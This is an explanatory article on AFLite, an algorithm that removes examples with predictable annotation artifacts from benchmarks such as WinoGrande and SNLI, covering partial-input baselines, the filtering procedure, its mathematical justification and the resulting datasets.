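# AFLite: adversarial filtering of annotation artifacts from multiple-choice benchmarks

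## What are annotation artifacts, and why do they inflate test scores?

AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", is an algorithm for cleaning the datasets used to train and test AI models. It removes the examples whose answers a group of very simple classifiers can predict too reliably. *WINOGRANDE* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to build WinoGrande, a large set of commonsense puzzles about which of two things a sentence refers to. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) then gave a theoretical justification for the algorithm and applied it to other language and image datasets. Most of this work came out of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle. It was a response to models scoring well on reasoning tests for reasons that had little to do with reasoning, a problem that had become hard to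 ignore by 2018.

### One pool, two halves

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers, and a model's score is the share it gets right. Many benchmarks are multiple choice because a computer can grade the answers unambiguously. Benchmark makers usually collect one large pool of examples, shuffle it, and split it into a training set and a test set.

Although no test question appears in the training part, the two parts share their writers, instructions and source texts. Any regularity in the pool therefore turns up in both, whether or not it has anything to do with the skill, and a model that learns it in training can use it on the test. Suppose 40% of the questions in a two-option test contain some giveaway. A model that has learned only the giveaway gets those right, guesses on the other 60%, and scores about 70%. On questions from another source, without the giveaway, the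 same model drops to 50%. Le Bras and colleagues start from a real pattern of this sort, in which networks that matched or beat people on well-known benchmarks did considerably worse on data from elsewhere.

An annotation artifact is an unintended pattern in how people wrote or collected a dataset that gives away the answer without the skill being tested. Some artifacts occur within a single item. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 expert-written problems from 2011, consists of twin sentences, which are nearly identical pairs in which changing one word changes the answer. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "small" replaces "large", "it" refers to the suitcase. In a pair from a later dataset in the same style, the lions ate the zebras because they are predators, or because they are meaty. "Predators" appears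 near "lions" far more often than near "zebras" in ordinary text, so a program that has only counted which words occur together can pick the lions without understanding the sentence.

Winograd problems were supposed to exclude such associations, but *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (Trichelair, Emami and colleagues, 2018) found them in 13.5% of the original set. The largest language model tested, a version of OpenAI's GPT-2, resolved 91.9% of the associative sentences under its better scoring method and 65.7% of the others. The associative group has only about 37 sentences, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the other language models tested also did much better on that group.

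### Habits that show only in bulk

A careful editor could catch the lions, but other artifacts can't be seen in any single item because they only show up when many writers do the same thing. The best evidence for them comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels. If the premise is true, "entailment" means the hypothesis must be true, "contradiction" means it must be false, and "neutral" means it could be either.

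To build SNLI, a dataset of roughly 550,000 such pairs, its makers showed paid online workers a photo caption and had them write one hypothesis for each label. The example caption in the instructions described two dogs running through a field. The entailed hypothesis was "There are animals outdoors", the neutral one was about puppies running to catch a stick, and the contradictory one was about the pets being on a couch.

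In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained an off-the-shelf text classifier to label each hypothesis without its premise. The classifier treats a sentence as an unordered bag of words and word pairs. It labeled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a successor with more varied sources, it reached 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, compared with about 35% for the same baseline.

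The workers' habits explain much of this. "Animal" and "outdoors" marked entailment, as they did in the instructions, and purpose clauses marked neutral hypotheses. "Nobody" and "no" marked contradiction. So did "sleeping", which contradicts almost anything a person in a photo might be doing, and "cat", because many of the photos showed dogs. Length was also a clue. The median neutral hypothesis had nine words or punctuation marks, while 60% of entailed ones had seven or fewer. No single habit accounts for the result. The five most telling words for contradiction in SNLI each occur in at most 3.2% of the contradictions, so a person reading examples one at a time would miss the pattern that a program could find in half a million.

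Gururangan and colleagues then split the test set into "easy" items, which their premise-blind classifier had got right, and "hard" ones, which it had not. The best of three leading inference systems scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. Some of that gap is surely inflation. It is probably an overestimate, though, since an item that yields to word counting may also be simpler in the ordinary sense. ("Animal" really does follow from "dog".)

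### What a blindfolded model reveals

A premise-blind classifier is a partial-input baseline, a model that receives only part of each example. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes building one by stripping every training and test example down to the chosen part, training a new model from scratch on the stripped training set, and scoring it on the stripped test set. Entailment is a relation between two sentences, so one sentence should not determine the label. If the model does well anyway, the part it received must carry information about the answer.

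Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested a hypothesis-only model on ten inference datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. The model beat the score from always guessing the most common label on six of them, reached 69.0% accuracy on SNLI, and on one dataset outperformed the best published system that used both sentences. They note that some of this success may come from knowledge of the world. Recognizing that a hypothesis is absurd without seeing the premise takes some understanding, though not the kind the task was meant to measure.

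A high partial-input score shows that a shortcut exists, but not that a model given the whole input uses it. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) edited the premises of examples that a partial-input model had labeled correctly, so that the right label changed. Models trained on full inputs still used the new premise, even against a strong cue in the hypothesis. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers more tasks and reports that reliance on the shortcut depends on the task and the data.

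A low score is even weaker evidence. Feng and colleagues built a version of SNLI with a code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, so that only the two together revealed the label. Every partial-input baseline fails on this dataset, but a model that sees both sentences can score 100% without understanding either. Something similar happens in the real data. Their hypothesis-only model scored 70.1% on SNLI. Adding the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, which means the extra word solved 15% of the items that had counted as hard. In one of these items, the model saw the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the single word "camera". The correct label is contradiction, and the nearest training examples suggest that the model found it because children near cameras in photo captions are usually smiling.

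### The same problem in large language models

For multiple-choice tests, the counterpart to the hypothesis-only model is one that receives the answer options without the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to choose answers from the options alone and tested it on unseen items.

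| Benchmark | What it tests | Guessing | Options only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, revised | Resisting common misconceptions | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions, ten options | 10% | 41% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a described event continues | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag | A corrected subset of HellaSwag | 25% | 93% |

The TruthfulQA figure is awkward because that benchmark had just been repaired. Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja had shown that picking the odd one out among the original options often gave the correct answer, and its makers cut the options to two in response. True and false answers were still separable after the repair, and *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) later tied part of that separation to surface cues such as negation. Some giveaways in MMLU-Pro are obvious. In one physics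 question, nine of the ten options have units, and the keyed answer is the only one without them, "0".

These figures come from a model trained specifically to find the pattern. Without that training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, compared with 41% after it. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, one of the study's co-authors, writing as shash42, argues that the shortcut matters even if current models don't use it, because once a benchmark becomes popular, people and training procedures optimize for its score until they find the easiest way to raise it.

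Newer models need less help to guess the answers. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) gave GPT-5.6 only the four answer options from each of 8,128 exam items for Ukrainian judges. It picked the official answer 51.5% of the time, even though Ovcharov had removed the items that another model could guess.

It is less clear than it was for SNLI whether all of this should be called an "artifact". Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, read the written reasoning of models answering ARC, a set of school science questions, from the options alone. In some traces, the models relied on cues like the "messiest" number. In others, they recalled facts, or tried to guess the missing question and then answer it. When they guessed the question, it matched the real one for 83% of correct answers and 9% of wrong ones.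 In medicine, *From Small to Large* (2026) reports that the strongest models can reconstruct about a quarter of hidden exam questions from their four options. This bypasses the test but requires medical knowledge. For a modern model, a high options-only score is a reason to inspect the items, but not yet proof that they are faulty.

### Dots on a sheet of paper

Counting words revealed the artifacts "nobody" and "cat", but finding patterns that no one has thought to count requires a different representation of the text. Before a neural network produces an answer, it turns each example *x* into a long list of numbers called an embedding, written Φ(*x*). Networks tend to give similar embeddings to examples that they treat alike. Fine-tuning means taking a network already trained on a large amount of general text and training it further on a small labeled set. This changes the embeddings so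 that they hold whatever helps with the new task, including artifacts.

Imagine that the list had only two numbers. Every example would then be a dot on a sheet of paper. Color a dot blue if option 1 is the right answer and red if option 2 is. A linear classifier is a straight line across the sheet, with "blue" as its prediction on one side and "red" on the other. Logistic regression is a standard way to choose the line. It computes a weighted sum of the coordinates,

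*s* = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + *b*,

and converts it into a probability of blue, 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). With weights of 2 and −1 and *b* = 0, a dot at (1.5, 0.5) has *s* = 2.5 and a 92% probability of being blue, while a dot exactly on the line gets 50%. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the known colors as well as a straight line allows. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, and the line becomes a flat surface in a space nobody can draw, but the arithmetic stays the same. For three labels the model computes one sum per label and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The hypothesis-only model in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) has this form: a network turns the hypothesis into an embedding, and a linear layer turns the embedding into three probabilities.

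A straight line can't separate blue and red dots that are thoroughly mixed. But if the dots form two clumps, a line fitted to some of them will also sort dots it was not fitted to, so something in the embedding tracks the answer in a very simple way. Sakaguchi and colleagues plotted WinoGrande this way and found such clumps in the unfiltered data. The clumps alone don't show whether the network has picked up an artifact or learned the skill.

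### Filtering before AFLite

The first adversarial filter targeted artifacts while the dataset was being built. For *SWAG*, Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) built 113,000 questions from video captions. Each question gives the start of a scene, such as a woman sitting down at a piano on stage, and four possible endings. The correct ending usually came from the real caption. A language model generated 1,023 candidate wrong endings for each scene, and the filter selected which ones to use.

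In each round, the filter split the data at random, 80% to 20%, and trained a model on the larger part to tell real endings from generated ones. It then identified wrong endings in the smaller part that the model rated below the real one, and replaced up to two per scene with candidates that the model rated more likely to be real. The model combined four classifiers that used only stylistic features, such as word choice and length. Their joint accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance over the rounds. Crowd workers then removed bad items. People answered 88% of the finished questions correctly, while the best system at the time answered 59.2% correctly.

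That did not last, because Google's BERT, released the same year, reached 86.7%. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated why in *HellaSwag* and found that BERT still got 74.8% from the endings alone, and 60.4% when they also scrambled the words of each ending. The generated text had a distinctive style that the old filter was too weak to detect. Switching to BERT as the filter was not enough to fix this. Accuracy on endings from the old generator levelled off at roughly 75%, because too few of them were convincing. When BERT filtered endings generated by OpenAI's GPT instead, accuracy fell below 30%.

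HellaSwag therefore used GPT to generate wrong endings and BERT to filter them, and added longer passages from how-to articles. People scored 95.6% on it and BERT 47.3%. Zellers and colleagues concluded that benchmarks must evolve along with models. Feng and colleagues argued from the example of SWAG that filtering against weak classifiers may yield a dataset just hard enough to fool those classifiers. Chandak and colleagues later got 87% on HellaSwag from the endings alone, which suggests that the stronger filter only delayed the problem.

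Sakaguchi and colleagues kept the repeated rounds of training and removal, but AFLite deletes whole examples, whereas the earlier method replaced wrong answers. AFLite therefore needs no text generator, works on questions that people wrote, and adds no machine-written endings with a telltale style. It also needs far less compute, because it fine-tunes a network once, stores the embeddings, and then trains only linear classifiers, while the HellaSwag filter reset BERT and fine-tuned it again in every round.

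## How does AFLite choose the examples to discard?

AFLite does its heavy computation before any filtering starts. The dataset's makers fine-tune a neural network, called the adversary model, on a small random part of their data, called the warm-up sample. The finished dataset will be hard for this model. For WinoGrande, Sakaguchi and colleagues had about 53,000 questions that had passed human checks. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on 5,000 of them, used another 1,000 to check its progress, and then discarded all 6,000. They ran the remaining 47,000 or so through the network once and saved each question's embedding, which is a row of numbers. The rest of the algorithm uses only these fixed embeddings and the known answers.

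AFLite has to discard the warm-up sample because the network trained on its answers. The network could have memorized those examples, which would make them look predictable whatever they contained. Discarding the sample removed about 11% of WinoGrande's questions. Le Bras and colleagues discarded 10% of SNLI and 20% of ImageNet, a large set of photos labeled by what they show. *PIQA* (2019), a multiple-choice benchmark about everyday physical knowledge, used 5,000 examples to fine-tune BERT-Large.

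AFLite also keeps the sample small because, with enough training data, the network would learn as much of the real skill as it could. Its embeddings would then separate right answers from wrong ones as well in sound questions as in flawed ones. A few thousand examples produce what *Back to Square One* (2021), a paper on artifacts in Winograd-style data, calls a "weak" model of the task. AFLite relies on the assumption that such a model picks up mostly shortcuts, and *Back to Square One* adds that it is unclear how free of artifacts the filtered data is.

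Some later users skip the fine-tuning. Namjoo and colleagues, for example, used the unmodified BGE-large, a general-purpose text-embedding model, when they ran AFLite on TruthfulQA in 2026. This saves data, which matters in a benchmark of 790 questions. But the embeddings then reflect general text rather than the task, so a linear classifier may have more trouble finding patterns specific to the dataset.

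### One round of filtering

AFLite trains a linear classifier on the embeddings of *t* randomly chosen examples and records the classifier's prediction for every other example. It repeats this *m* times, drawing a new random set each time. An example's predictability score is the share of its recorded predictions that are correct.

AFLite then removes the examples with the highest scores, up to *k* of them, provided that each scores at least τ. The next round starts over on the smaller dataset, with new random draws and new classifiers but the same embeddings. In pseudocode:

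```
S = all examples except the warm-up sample
while S has more than n examples:
    repeat m times:
        choose t examples from S at random
        train a linear classifier on their embeddings and answers
        record its prediction for every other example in S
    for each example in S:
        score = correct predictions / all predictions
    slice = up to k examples with the highest scores, none below τ
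    remove slice from S
    if slice has fewer than k examples: stop
return S
```

There are two ways for the loop to end. Either fewer than *k* examples reach the threshold, or the dataset has shrunk to its target size *n*. (Taken literally, the loop can undershoot the target, because it may remove a full slice from a dataset only slightly larger than *n*. Le Bras and colleagues avoid this in their text by capping the number of rounds at (|D| − *n*)/*k*, rounded down, where |D| is the number of examples at the start.)

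The two original papers use *n* and *m* differently. In the 2019 paper, *n* is the number of classifiers and *m* is the size of each classifier's training set. In the 2020 paper, *m* is the number of classifiers and *n* is the target size of the dataset.

| Quantity | 2020 paper | 2019 paper | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers per round | *m* | *n* | 64 |
| Training examples for each classifier | *t* | *m* | 10,000 |
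| Most examples removed per round | *k* | *k* | 500 |
| Score threshold | τ | τ | 0.75 |
| Target size of the dataset | *n* | none | none |

### Counting the votes

Sakaguchi and colleagues give these settings but not the number of votes per example or the number of rounds. The figures in the rest of this subsection are therefore calculated from the settings, not reported in the paper.

In the first round, each classifier trains on 10,000 of the 47,000 examples and predicts the other 37,000. Each classifier therefore has a 79% chance of predicting any given example, which gets about 50 predictions from the 64 classifiers. If 46 of those are correct, the example's score is 46/50, or 0.92. This is above 0.75, so the example is a candidate for removal, and AFLite removes it in this round if its score is among the 500 highest. When more than 500 examples tie at 1.0, which is likely if the answers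 form clumps, neither version of the pseudocode specifies which to remove first. The remaining examples go on to the next round.

The training size stays at 10,000 while the dataset shrinks, so each example gets fewer votes. By the time about 12,300 examples remain, each classifier predicts only 2,300 of them. An example then collects about 12 votes, though by chance some get as few as six and others as many as 18. With fewer votes, the scores are much noisier. If the classifiers would get an example right 60% of the time in the long run, its chance of reaching a score of 0.75 by luck is about 1% with 50 votes and about 23% with 12. Since AFLite never puts an example back, a lucky run of correct votes can remove it for good, while an unlucky run only postpones the decision to the next round.

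Filtering WinoGrande from 47,000 examples to 12,282 means removing about 34,700. At 500 per round, that takes about 70 rounds and nearly 4,500 small logistic regressions.

The 2019 version of AFLite has no target size, so that final size was a result of its stopping rule. It stops only when fewer than 500 examples qualify for removal or when the dataset is no larger than a single training draw of 10,000. WinoGrande stopped above 10,000, so the first condition must have ended the run. If the classifiers had been right exactly half the time on every remaining example, about 700 examples would still have reached 0.75 by chance, and filtering would have continued. Fewer than 500 did. So if the published settings are exact, the classifiers must by then have been wrong more often than right, on average, which means the embeddings had become mildly misleading to a linear classifier.

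### Why use many weak classifiers on unseen examples?

Linear classifiers take little compute, and their weakness is useful. A classifier powerful enough to do the task would also predict the answers to questions without artifacts, and the filter would delete those questions. A linear classifier can only use information that the embedding already represents in a simple form. However, Le Bras and colleagues define the method for any family of classifiers, including neural networks.

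A linear classifier could detect the paired code words that Feng and colleagues planted in SNLI only if the adversary model had already combined each pair in its embedding. The embeddings also never change, so AFLite cannot detect a new shortcut that a freshly trained network would find after another was removed. The HellaSwag filter could, because it fine-tunes its model repeatedly.

Predictions for unseen examples matter because a classifier with hundreds or thousands of weights can fit some of its training examples by chance. A correct prediction on an unseen example is better evidence of a pattern that runs through the dataset. Using unseen examples also matches how people will use the benchmark, training models on one part and testing them on another. Le Bras and colleagues cite the use of unseen examples as a difference from REPAIR, an earlier method that resamples a dataset according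 to a model's errors on its training examples.

The ensemble gives each example a graded score instead of a yes or no. With only one classifier, 10,000 of WinoGrande's examples would get no prediction in the first round, and the other 37,000 would get one each. Half of the examples on which the classifier does no better than chance would then score 1.0. With 50 predictions per example, the chance that such an example reaches 0.75 is under two in 10,000.

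### What AFLite tries to minimize

Sakaguchi and colleagues presented AFLite as a procedure, without formally stating its goal. Le Bras and colleagues stated it in terms of representation bias, which they define as the expected accuracy of a classifier trained on the embeddings of one part of a randomly split dataset and tested on the other part. They write it as R(Φ, *S*, M), where Φ stands for the embeddings, *S* for the dataset and M for the family of classifiers. (They describe it as the "best possible" accuracy on unseen examples, but the formula is an average over random splits.) If a two-option dataset has a representation bias of 0.9, a simple classifier can get most of the answers right from the embeddings alone, whereas a bias of 0.5 means it does no better than guessing.

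The ideal filter would then solve this problem:

choose *S* ⊂ D with |*S*| ≥ *n* so that R(Φ, *S*, M) is as small as possible.

Here *D* is the full dataset and |*S*| is the number of examples kept. Le Bras and colleagues call this ideal version AFOPT. Without the minimum size, the best subset might be a handful of examples that happen to contradict each other.

Representation bias is a property of a whole dataset, while a filter has to decide about single examples. The link between the two is a short derivation. Take one random split, in which the classifier trains on part of *S* and predicts the rest, *T*. Let *f*(*T*, *i*) be 1 if the classifier gets example *i* right and 0 if it gets it wrong. Its accuracy on this split is

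(1/|*T*|) · Σ *f*(*T*, *i*), summed over the examples *i* in *T*.

To get the representation bias, average this over all possible splits, weighting each by its probability *q*(*T*):

R = Σ over *T* of *q*(*T*) · (1/|*T*|) · Σ over *i* in *T* of *f*(*T*, *i*).

This adds things up split by split. Adding them up example by example gives the same total:

R = Σ over *i* in *S* of Σ over every *T* containing *i* of *q*(*T*) · *f*(*T*, *i*)/|*T*|.

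Now let *q*(*i*) be the chance that a random *T* contains example *i*. Multiplying and dividing by it turns the inner sum into an average over just those splits in which the classifier predicts *i*:

R = Σ over *i* in *S* of *q*(*i*) · (average of *f*(*T*, *i*)/|*T*| when *T* contains *i*).

AFLite always uses the same training size within a round, and every split of that size is equally likely. In that case *q*(*i*) is simply |*T*|/|*S*|. The two |*T*| terms cancel, which leaves

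R = (1/|*S*|) · Σ over *i* in *S* of (how often classifiers that did not train on *i* get it right).

In the long run, the predictability score equals the expression in the last bracket, so representation bias is the dataset's average predictability score. The 2020 paper's notation can be confusing because its formula includes the factor 1/|*S*| in each score, which makes the scores add up to R, while its pseudocode omits the factor. Only the pseudocode scores range from 0 to 1, so a threshold of 0.75 makes sense only for them.

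Suppose a dataset has four examples, and each of 20 splits leaves two of them for the classifier to predict. Each example gets ten of the 40 predictions. If the classifiers are right about the examples ten, nine, six and five times, the scores are 1.0, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, which average 0.75. The classifiers got 30 of the 40 predictions right, so their average accuracy across splits is also 0.75.

The rewriting is useful mainly because it shows how much each example contributes to the total, and so which ones to remove first. Le Bras and colleagues present it as a computational shortcut, since it replaces a sum over an exponential number of splits with a sum over examples, but each example's score is still an average over a huge number of splits. AFLite makes the scores practical to compute by estimating them from a random sample of *m* splits.

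### Why AFLite can't simply find the best subset

Finding the best subset directly would mean scoring every possible subset, with separate classifiers trained for each. There are about 138 billion ways to keep 20 examples out of 40, and the number of ways to keep 12,282 out of 47,000 has about 11,700 digits.

AFLite rescores the remaining examples after each round of deletions, because an example's score depends on which other examples are in the dataset. Suppose 100 questions in a two-option test share some cue, and option 1 is the answer to 80 of them. Classifiers learn that the cue means option 1, so those 80 questions score close to 1 and the other 20 close to 0. If the filter scored everything once and deleted all 80, option 2 would be the answer to every remaining question with the cue, and the cue would predict the answer perfectly.

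Removing 20 at a time, with new scores after each removal, turns out much better. The 80 questions become 60, then 40, then 20. At that point the cue goes with each answer equally often, classifiers can't use it, and the scores drop below the threshold. (They drop slightly below one half, in fact. Leaving one question out of the training data tips the count toward the opposite answer, so predictions for the missing question lean the wrong way. A similar effect may explain why WinoGrande's classifiers seem to have ended up below chance.)

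Namjoo and colleagues measured how much rescoring matters, with their own filter rather than AFLite. Their filter uses six surface features of an answer, including its length and negations, and removes the question whose two answers most reinforce the overall pattern. They judged the result by AUC, the chance that a classifier rates a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. TruthfulQA started at 0.715. When they scored all 790 questions once and deleted them in that fixed order, the AUC never fell below 0.583, however many they deleted. When they rescored after every removal, it fell to 0.51 with 401 questions remaining. The filter also restores some deleted questions at the end, but only where this keeps the AUC under the limit, so restoration can't explain the lower AUC.

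Some researchers run AFLite for only one round. *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023), a study of how models reason about the order of events, describes a single pass with 20 logistic regressions and a threshold of 0.8. Le Bras and colleagues tried a single pass with just one model on SNLI and found it less effective than the full procedure.

### Three ways to remove examples

If scores change after every removal, the most careful approach is to remove the most predictable example, rescore everything, and repeat. Le Bras and colleagues call this the simple greedy approach. For WinoGrande, it would have required about 34,700 rounds and more than two million logistic regressions. AFLite instead uses greedy slicing, which removes the *k* most predictable examples at once and then rescores. A larger *k* saves computation but risks overshooting, as in the example with the cue.

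The third option, slice sampling, also removes *k* examples per round but chooses them at random, with probabilities proportional to their scores. In the dataset of four, the scores add up to 3.0, so the example with a score of 1.0 has a one in three chance of being removed first, and the one with 0.5 has a one in six chance. With *k* = 2, greedy slicing always removes the two most predictable examples, while slice sampling removes that pair only about 29% of the time. The sampling takes little computation. The Gumbel trick adds a random number from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each score and removes the *k* examples with the highest totals, which gives exactly the right probabilities.

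All three approaches rank examples by their current scores, without accounting for how removing some would affect the others. Accounting for this would require retraining the classifiers without each candidate slice before choosing one. Le Bras and colleagues suggest that this could improve the results, but say that the approaches requiring less computation already worked well. They leave an experimental comparison of the three for future work and prove no bound on how far AFLite's result can fall short of the best subset, so the main argument for greedy slicing is that it takes little computation.

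### Settings for other datasets

Le Bras and colleagues used the following settings to filter the benchmarks on which they retested models. QNLI asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

| Dataset | *m* | *t* | *k* | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 64 | 50,000 | 10,000 | τ = 0.75 |
| MultiNLI | 64 | 40,000 | 10,000 | τ = 0.75 |
| QNLI | 64 | 10,000 | 2,000 | τ = 0.75 |
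| ImageNet | 64 | 32,700 | 33,600 | *n* = 640,000 |

The last column has one entry per dataset because the threshold τ and the target size *n* constrain each other. The threshold determines how many examples remain, and the target size determines how predictable the remaining examples may be, so in practice people set only one of them. A lower threshold makes the filter stricter. Le Bras and colleagues made two filtered versions of SNLI. The threshold in the table left 92,000 training examples, which they used as a harder benchmark. For experiments on how well models generalize to other datasets, they fixed the size at 182,000, because a model needs a reasonable amount of training data to generalize.

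For the language datasets, *t* was chosen to roughly match the size of the warm-up sample, which was set by looking at how quickly accuracy grows when training data is scarce. The available computing power determined *m* and *k*. These settings are therefore practical compromises, and their effects differ between datasets. SNLI has about 495,000 examples after the warm-up sample is removed, so reaching 92,000 takes about 40 rounds. Each example gets about 58 votes in the first round and about 29 near the end, compared with about 12 near the end in WinoGrande, so SNLI's late scores are less noisy. But by the end, SNLI's slice of 10,000 is 11% of the remaining examples, compared with 4% for WinoGrande's slice, so each round is cruder.

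ImageNet has the largest *k* in the table, and its warm-up sample was also a larger share of the data than SNLI's. RoBERTa already encodes a great deal of general knowledge of language, so a little fine-tuning is enough to produce useful embeddings. Without a comparable pretrained model for images, Le Bras and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B7, then a leading image classifier, from scratch on the 20% warm-up sample and used the 2,560 numbers it computes for each picture as its embedding. At the other extreme, for a small artificial dataset, they trained 128 classifiers per round on 100 examples each and removed one example at a time, a simple greedy approach.

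Later users have mostly kept these numbers. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) reused WinoGrande's settings for two other multiple-choice benchmarks about everyday situations, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, with a variant of AFLite that filters only the test data.

Namjoo and colleagues kept the 64 classifiers but had far too little data for AFLite's other settings. They trained each classifier on a random half of the remaining questions and had it predict the other half, keeping each question's correct and incorrect answers in the same half. A question's score was the average of its two answers' scores. They removed ten questions per round and always kept at least 300. Because the halves were equal, each answer got about 32 predictions in every round, so the scores didn't become noisier from a lack of predictions,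 but the training sets shrank from 395 questions to about 150.

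## How was WinoGrande filtered, and what did the filter find?

Sakaguchi and colleagues built WinoGrande to succeed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 expert-written problems that includes the one about the trophy and the suitcase. Hector Levesque proposed the challenge in 2010 as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis, in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated it. Changing the verb changes who "they" refers to, and a reader seems to need some knowledge of councils and protests to tell which group is meant.

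Levesque required both sentences in such a pair to read so naturally that people hardly notice the ambiguity. The answer must not be obvious from basic facts about word meaning (pills can't be pregnant) or from simple counts of which words occur together. The organizers planned to test programs on one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A clue in the words the two sentences share points to the same answer in both, so it is right for exactly one of them. A program that always picks the nearer noun, for example, has an expected score of 50%, and a program can only do better by using the word that differs between the sentences.

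Good pairs were hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the collection, managed about three an hour, and many promising sentences had no workable counterpart.

Programs did badly on the challenge for years. It ran as a competition only once, in 2016, and the best of six entrants scored 58% on a preliminary round of 60 simpler pronoun problems. In 2018, systems based on BERT did no better on a true-or-false version of it than they would have by always giving the most common answer. A year later, a new system scored 89.0% on that version.

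Sakaguchi and colleagues had results like this in mind when they wrote that models had reached around 90%. Scores on the 273 original problems were lower. Kocijan and colleagues list 72.5% in May 2019, and 90.1% only in November, when RoBERTa was trained on WinoGrande itself. People score about 92%. Still, progress had been so fast that it was reasonable to ask whether the models had acquired common sense or could answer the problems without it. Some may even have been trained on the problems, since *Back to Square One* found the trophy sentence on web pages that were probably in RoBERTa's training text.

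### From 77,000 questions to 12,282

Each WinoGrande sentence has a blank where the original challenge has a pronoun, and the task is to choose which of two names or objects fills it. Sakaguchi and colleagues hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to write the sentences in pairs. People who write many such sentences tend to repeat themselves, so each writer had to include a word from a randomly chosen how-to article. Sentences had to be 15 to 30 words long, and the two in a pair had to share at least 70% of their words. Some pairs involved two people of the same gender with contrasting traits, and others involved two objects.

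Three other workers then checked each question. A question passed if most of them chose the intended answer, they agreed that one option was clearly more plausible, and the answer could not be guessed by association with the words around the blank. About a third of the questions failed.

| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Written by crowd workers | 77,000 |
| Passed the human checks | 53,000 |
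| After removal of the warm-up sample | 47,000 |
| Retained by AFLite | 12,282 |

The retained questions became a training set of 9,248, a development set of 1,267 for tuning models, and a test set of 1,767. AFLite discarded about three quarters of the questions it processed, even though people had approved all of them. At the published pay rates, writing and checking the whole collection cost roughly $22,000, or about $1.80 per retained question.

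Sakaguchi and colleagues also released about 31,000 of the removed questions as extra training material. Together with the 9,248, these make up the full, unfiltered training set. (The 2019 paper gives its size as 40,938, while the copy on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, has 40,398. Two digits seem to have changed places.)

AFLite removed about 34,700 questions, but some 3,600 of them are missing from the release, and the paper does not explain why. Part of the reason may be that the full training set consists entirely of twins. If AFLite removed one twin and the other went into the test set, adding the removed one to the training set would have broken that rule and put a near copy of a test question into the training data. Judging by how many development questions lack a twin, this could account for at most about half of the missing questions.

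### Loved balls and dull blocks

Sakaguchi and colleagues published two example pairs that AFLite removed and two that it kept. In one removed pair, a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores blocks because he finds them "exciting" in one sentence and "dull" in the other. In the second removed pair, William can climb only beginner walls while Jason climbs advanced ones because he is very "weak" or very "strong".

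A program can solve both pairs with only a rough sense of which words are positive or negative and which option each is attached to. The positive word "loved" goes with the balls and the negative word "ignored" goes with the blocks, so "exciting" matches the balls and "dull" matches the blocks. An earlier draft of the paper has a similar example, in which a rock keeps its balance while a log tumbles because it was "better" or "poorly" situated for stability.

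The retained pairs have no such match. In one, Robert wakes up at nine and Samuel at six, so "he" has either less or more time to get ready for school, depending on the version. Neither hour is good or bad in itself, and the reader has to work out that getting up later leaves less time. In the other pair, a baby bottle and a toy have fallen, and "it" stops a child's crying when the child is either hungry or full.

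In the mood-matching pattern, "exciting" favors whichever option the sentence has already presented positively, whether that is option 1 or option 2, so counting single words would miss it. Counting would reveal an artifact like the one in SNLI, where "nobody" signaled contradiction wherever it appeared.

It's less clear that the pattern is spurious. People do tend to ignore things they find dull, and weak climbers do stick to easy walls, so a model with common sense would also get these questions right. The objection is that a model without common sense could too. Sakaguchi and colleagues chose these examples by hand and did not report how many of the removed questions fit the pattern, so the paper doesn't show whether mood matching explains most of the 34,700 removals or a small part.

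### How far apart are the two answers?

To quantify the clumps of dots described earlier, Sakaguchi and colleagues reduced each question's embedding to a single number, its position along the direction in which the embeddings vary most. They drew one histogram for questions whose answer is option 1 and another for those whose answer is option 2. They then calculated the KL divergence between the two, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical.

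Before filtering, the divergence between the two groups was 2.53. Removing questions at random left it at 2.51, so shrinking the dataset does not by itself make the groups more similar. A filter based on word counts reduced the divergence to 2.42, and AFLite reduced it to 0.12.

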